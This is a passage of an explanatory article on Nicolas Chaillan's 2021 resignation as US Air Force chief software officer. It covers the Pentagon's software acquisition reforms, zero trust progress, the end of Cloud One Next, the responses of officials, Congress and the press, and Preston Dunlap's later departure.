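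Even so, it gives Chaillan most of the minimum he demanded. The Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* guidance adds that senior buyers should require programmes that do not use the pathway to justify that choice. A manager starting a custom software project now needs a good reason to avoid DevSecOps or something like it. Chaillan thought there could be no such reason, but some flexibility makes sense. The software inside a new missile, for example, cannot go into service before the missile does, which is why the 2020 rules treat software built into weapons separately.

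More than 80 programmes were using the pathway in 2025, according to AFCEA's *DOD Strives To Revolutionize Software Acquisition*. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* of July 2026 found that weapons programmes had also increased their use of modern methods outside the pathway, so that figure understates how far the methods have spread. But DefenseScoop reports that buying staff do not always know about the flexible methods available to them, and officials planned more training. A mandate would not achieve much without people who understand it, which was also Chaillan's complaint about the majors.

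### Zero trust and log-ins since 2021

Sherman, who became the Pentagon's chief information officer soon after Chaillan left, agreed that the department's security was not good enough. He told the Senate that existing defences had worked against fairly unsophisticated attackers in the past, but that "DoD needs to do better" against stronger ones. His solution was zero trust, starting with a department-wide identity, credential and access management (ICAM) system in early 2022.

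Progress was slower than that date suggests. The Defense Information Systems Agency deployed a hub to help organisations adopt the shared ICAM service in January 2024, according to testimony in May 2025 by Katie Arrington, then the acting chief information officer. Her office published its framework for "federation" that November. Under federation, each organisation can keep its own log-in system but accept identity checks made by the others. Arrington still listed ICAM and zero trust among the department's top priorities, more than three years after Sherman planned to start.

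The department's 2022 zero trust strategy requires every part of the Pentagon to achieve at least 91 specific improvements by 30 September 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD CIO John Sherman departing at the end of June*. As of December 2026, a reliable public count of how many are complete is hard to find. Chaillan had good reason to worry about the slow pace, but it is less clear that inexperienced officers caused it. Sherman blamed the department's size and complexity, which make it difficult to adapt existing systems.

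### The end of Cloud One Next

Chaillan had wanted leaders to fund shared services, including Cloud One. In 2025, Hegseth cancelled Cloud One Next, the contract through which Cloud One's users bought cloud computing, and said this would save $1.4 billion. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Canceled the Air Force’s $1.4B ‘Cloud One’ Contract*, that was the most the contractor could have billed, and customers would still have to buy cloud services elsewhere. An Air Force member who had worked with Cloud One said its bulk discounts could have been worth up to $300 million.

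A former Defense Department official told the magazine that Cloud One was "a badly designed, overpriced, Frankenstein's monster", and that the cost of running it cancelled out the discounts. He said it had never attracted enough customers to pay for the staff it needed, which created a huge backlog. He and Cloud One's defenders all spoke anonymously, and some of the defenders had worked on it. The shortage of staff fits Chaillan's complaint about funding, but more money would not have fixed a bad design.

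The customers had to move to the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract for the whole department. Jack Wilmer, a former Pentagon deputy chief information officer, argued that the government gets better terms by buying together. The move is consistent with Chaillan's dislike of separate systems, even though it meant dismantling a service he had championed. But a Cloud One programme manager said the new contract offered fewer of the services customers were using, and that some might have to rebuild their software. The move was due to finish in summer 2026, about a year before the new contract would expire and customers would have to move again.

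## How officials, Congress and the press responded

### The Air Force's first replies

On the day Chaillan posted his letter, the Air Force said little beyond accepting his resignation and telling Defense One that it had not yet identified an acting successor. Chaillan had recommended someone but did not know whether the Air Force would take his advice.

A spokesperson and the office of Lauren Knausenberger, the chief information officer, both declined to comment on the criticism to Air Force Times. Chaillan had publicly appealed on Knausenberger's behalf, saying she could "get things done faster" than anyone else he knew, as quoted in Federal News Network's *In goodbye message, Chaillan unloads his frustrations over DoD’s technology culture, processes*. This put her in an awkward position, because agreeing with him would have made her seem to be asking for a bigger job.

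Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall gave reporters a fuller answer on 20 September, at the Air Force Association's annual conference. He said he had spoken to Chaillan, who had raised many of the same points before as part of his job. "He has some concerns that I think are being addressed," Kendall said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He promised to keep looking into them and "make sure that they are", FCW reports.

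Kendall had taken office only in July, so he was mostly answering for other people's decisions. He confirmed Chaillan's claim that he had complained internally before complaining in public. But Kendall did not say which concerns he meant, who was dealing with them or when they would finish. He could not have settled all of them himself, since the Joint Staff had turned down the JADC2 prototype.

Costello and Richardson replied in more detail the next day. Chaillan answered Costello that time would tell whether actions matched words, and the same is true of Kendall's promise.

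### The meeting and the unpaid role

Lieutenant Colonel Justin Brockhoff, an Air Force spokesperson, later described Kendall's conversation with Chaillan in an email to The Washington Times (2021). He wrote that Kendall had thanked Chaillan and wished him well, that the two had discussed Chaillan's recommendations for future software development, and that they had "left open the potential to engage in future discussions".

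Chaillan told the newspaper that Kendall had approached him about becoming an unpaid consultant and that he had agreed. He took this as a sign that Kendall was serious, because most people in that position "would just not care and move on". Brockhoff's statement does not mention a consulting role. Both accounts could be true if Kendall's offer was informal, but it is unclear whether Chaillan ever did any consulting.

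The newspaper published the statement on 13 October and wrote that the Air Force had sought Chaillan's input after he resigned and warned about China. But Kendall had said on 20 September that he and Chaillan had spoken, and Chaillan recalled that the approach came "right after" he announced his exit. Kendall was therefore responding to the resignation, about three weeks before Chaillan's warnings about China became widely known.

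### Rounds's question in the Senate

The resignation came up in Congress on 5 October, when the Senate Armed Services Committee questioned Andrew Hunter, the nominee to succeed Costello as head of Air Force acquisition. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota was the senior Republican on the cybersecurity subcommittee.

Rounds said the resignation had "highlighted a growing concern and frustration" about the lack of investment in technology for joint command and control, according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nomination* (2021). "More importantly," he said, it had shown how hard it was to recruit and keep talented people in critical positions. He asked Hunter how he would deal with this and with the "bureaucratic red tape" limiting innovation.

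Rounds read the letter fairly on JADC2 but selectively on talent. Chaillan had complained less about recruitment than about what happened to specialists after the Pentagon hired them. Rounds also left out Congress's part in the red tape, such as the limits on moving money between projects, and did not mention artificial intelligence.

Hunter did not comment on Chaillan or the letter. He agreed that the department should buy software differently, because processes designed for "a more industrial-type development approach" struggled to keep up with software. He said that Congress had already provided alternative methods and that his task would be to find the ones that had worked in trials and use them more widely. He also called the skills of the acquisition workforce "a top priority".

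Later in the hearing, Senator Joe Manchin called duplication between the services "mind-boggling". Hunter replied that even some Air Force systems from the same manufacturer could not communicate with each other, although the service was working on it. He in effect conceded one of Chaillan's points, but nobody connected his reply to the letter.

Chaillan told The Washington Times (2021) that he was willing to testify to Congress, as long as part of the session was unclassified so that the public could hear him.

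### The coverage in September

Most of the early reports appeared in defence or government technology trade publications and concentrated on money, staffing and IT. Federal News Network printed some of the longest excerpts and linked them to a recent interview in which Chaillan had complained of too much talk and too little action. Everstine's *USAF Chief Software Officer Steps Down, Criticizes Pentagon*, in Aviation Week, reported that Chaillan had criticised the Air Force for failing to fund and prioritise cybersecurity. A summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chief Software Officer* gives the loss of support for JADC2 technology as what finally led him to resign.

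Air Force Times reported Chaillan's warning that the Pentagon had to move faster to compete with China. The warning appeared well down the article, after his complaints about unqualified managers and old-fashioned ways of buying software.

### The Financial Times interview and the AI race

The emphasis of the response changed after the Financial Times published an interview with Chaillan on the weekend of 9 and 10 October. He said the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China" in 15 to 20 years, and that "it's already a done deal". He also compared the cyber defences of some parts of the government to a kindergarten.

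General news outlets combined the interview with the resignation, which was by then more than five weeks old. *Pentagon official quits claiming US cybersecurity is ‘kindergarten’ compared to China* (Spocchia, 2021), published by The Independent on 11 October, calls Chaillan the Air Force's first "head of cybersecurity". It mentions that he had blamed "detractors" in the department, then says he "did not elaborate further on his departure" until the interview. He had in fact given his reasons at length in September, but someone who read only this article would think he had been hiding his real motive.

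Three days later, Fox News published *Pentagon official resigns in protest over US lagging behind China in AI* (2021). The article quotes only the letter's title and a passage about China. It omits the missing billets, the JADC2 money and the state of the Pentagon's computers.

Chaillan encouraged this interpretation. He told Fox News, "I resigned because I wanted to raise the alarm," and said AI would be "driving the show" in 10 to 20 years. He also softened what he had told the Financial Times, insisting that the United States had not yet lost but would have no chance in 15 years "if we don't wake up now". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier description of the outcome as "a done deal". He may have exaggerated in the first interview to get attention, or he may have been correcting the impression it left.

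### What he had written about China

The letter's passage on China is about population, efficiency and his children's future. Chaillan wrote that in 20 years "our children" would have no chance of competing in a world where China had "the drastic advantage of population". Elsewhere he wrote that "while we wasted time in bureaucracy, our adversaries moved further ahead", and that he felt he was letting his children down by leaving. The published excerpts mention AI as something his team had successfully put on military jets, and he did not give a lost AI race as a reason for resigning.

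Nextgov, a specialist publication, reported in October that Chaillan had already been warning for months about China's heavier investment in AI. It also reported that his reasons for leaving went far beyond China, and that many came from finding solutions to "the same old problems" and then not getting the support to use them. This account was still consistent with his September letter, while Fox News was presenting his resignation as a protest about AI.

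In both the letter and the interviews, Chaillan thought the Pentagon's slow buying and poor IT would leave the United States unable to compete with a much larger country. The October interviews were mainly about this result, while the September letter had dealt mainly with its causes. His remedies hardly changed. He told The Washington Times that the government should require DevSecOps for new programmes and invest in enterprise services. He said SpaceX could update its software in a day, whereas the government would take one to five years.

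Other parts of his October argument do not appear in the published excerpts of the letter. He complained that American technology companies were reluctant to work with the military, while China could force its companies to cooperate. He also objected to spending "50 to 60%" of the Pentagon's AI money on ethics, a high figure for which the newspaper gave no evidence. These claims concern national AI policy and would need different evidence from his complaints about billets and laptops.

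Pentagon spokesman John Kirby was asked on 12 October about Chaillan's interview, not his letter. He said Chaillan was "entitled to his views" and that the department was focused on advancing AI responsibly, according to Rev's *Pentagon John Kirby Press Conference Transcript October 12* (2021). Jim Waldo, a Harvard computer scientist, was less pessimistic than Chaillan. He told The Washington Times that much American innovation came from private companies and that "we haven't lost yet".

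The new focus on China made it easier for officials to avoid the letter's complaints. Kirby could answer a question about China by describing the department's commitment to AI, without explaining why a software office had no budget. But because of the interview, far more people heard of Chaillan, and few general outlets would have covered a dispute about staff posts.

Chaillan told Nextgov that he was getting death threats online from people who thought he was acting at China's urging. A few Pentagon officials accused him of creating operational and security problems with his public comments, which he denied.

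### The vacant post

On 1 October 2021 the Defense Department announced that Jason Weiss was its chief software officer. Weiss's post covered the whole department, so he did not replace Chaillan, whose post was in the Air Force. MeriTalk reports that Weiss had joined the Pentagon that January as director for software modernisation, after 20 years in the private sector. Chaillan was pleased that he would not be the Pentagon's "first and only" chief software officer.

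Chaillan's job was still vacant in December. Nextgov's *Air Force Chief Software Office Prepares ‘Big Questions’ for Next CSO* (2021) describes a small team preparing options for his successor. Major Christopher Olsen, a team member, said some of the questions came from "those things that Mr. Chaillan pointed out in his LinkedIn posts". He said staff at his level could not easily answer them, but wanted the next chief to be able to make decisions immediately.

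The letter had therefore influenced the office's work, but the office had no leader who could act on it. Many of its questions concerned "software factories", government-run teams that use DevSecOps to write software for the military. The best known, Kessel Run, started in 2017 and makes software for the centres that plan air operations. The Air Force had between 16 and 18 factories, according to reports from late 2021 and 2022, and the Army had one.

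By April 2022 Olsen was the office's military deputy and was still asking many of the same questions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force considering shaking up its software factories* (2022). These included how many factories the service needed, who should pay for them and how they should share work with traditional programme offices. One option was to combine factories. Another was to let any organisation start one when it saw a need, which might encourage new ideas but could also produce the duplication that Chaillan disliked. Olsen said there were "a lot of different opposing views" and would not say when leaders would decide.

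Olsen also said the factories were good at specialised work such as Kessel Run's but would never write all the software for something like the F-35. He thought the service needed "institutional mechanisms" for deciding which work should go to contractors (Reilly 2022, *Air Force CSO official touts benefits of software factories focused on ‘niche’*).

The office thus survived for at least seven months after Chaillan announced his resignation. What happened to his job is less clear, because a public announcement of a permanent successor is hard to find and the reports from April 2022 quote the deputy without naming a chief.

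### Preston Dunlap's resignation

On 18 April 2022 Preston Dunlap, the Air Force's first chief architect, confirmed in a LinkedIn post that he was leaving too. He had overseen the design of the Advanced Battle Management System. He wrote that when he arrived in 2019 he found "no budget, no authority, no alignment of vision, no people", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Outgoing 1st Chief Architect Officer Offers 4 Steps for Overcoming*. He urged officials to compete with China instead of each other. He learned while writing the post that the phone lines at the Pentagon's IT help desk were down, and added "It's 2022, folks", according to Bloomberg's *Another Pentagon Official Exits, Saying U.S. Is at Risk of Losing Tech* (2022).

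Dunlap's complaints closely resemble Chaillan's, which makes it harder to dismiss the letter as one man's grievance. But the two men's views were not entirely independent, since both had worked under Roper, shared his enthusiasm for commercial technology and lost his support when he left.

There is no evidence that the letter caused Dunlap to resign. He had agreed to stay for two years, then extended that to three. His role had also been shrinking. In November 2020 the Air Force gave another office responsibility for buying the battle management system, leaving Dunlap in charge of the system's experiments. Breaking Defense reports that Kendall later cancelled future rounds of those experiments because he wanted work that produced "specific, measurable improvements".

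Kendall praised Dunlap but would not commit to replacing him. He said the Air Force had people managing individual programmes but nobody "in charge of the overall design" of systems that had to work together. He wanted the Air Force to have a post with more responsibility for that design.

The Air Force later created a post along these lines. The department's announcement, *DAF announces new integrating program executive officer, ABMS execution construct*, put Brigadier General Luke Cropsey in charge of the battle management system and of making all the service's command-and-control programmes work together. Cropsey reported directly to Hunter, by then the head of Air Force acquisition. The service promised the new post "the authorities required" for the job, which Chaillan and Dunlap both said they had lacked.
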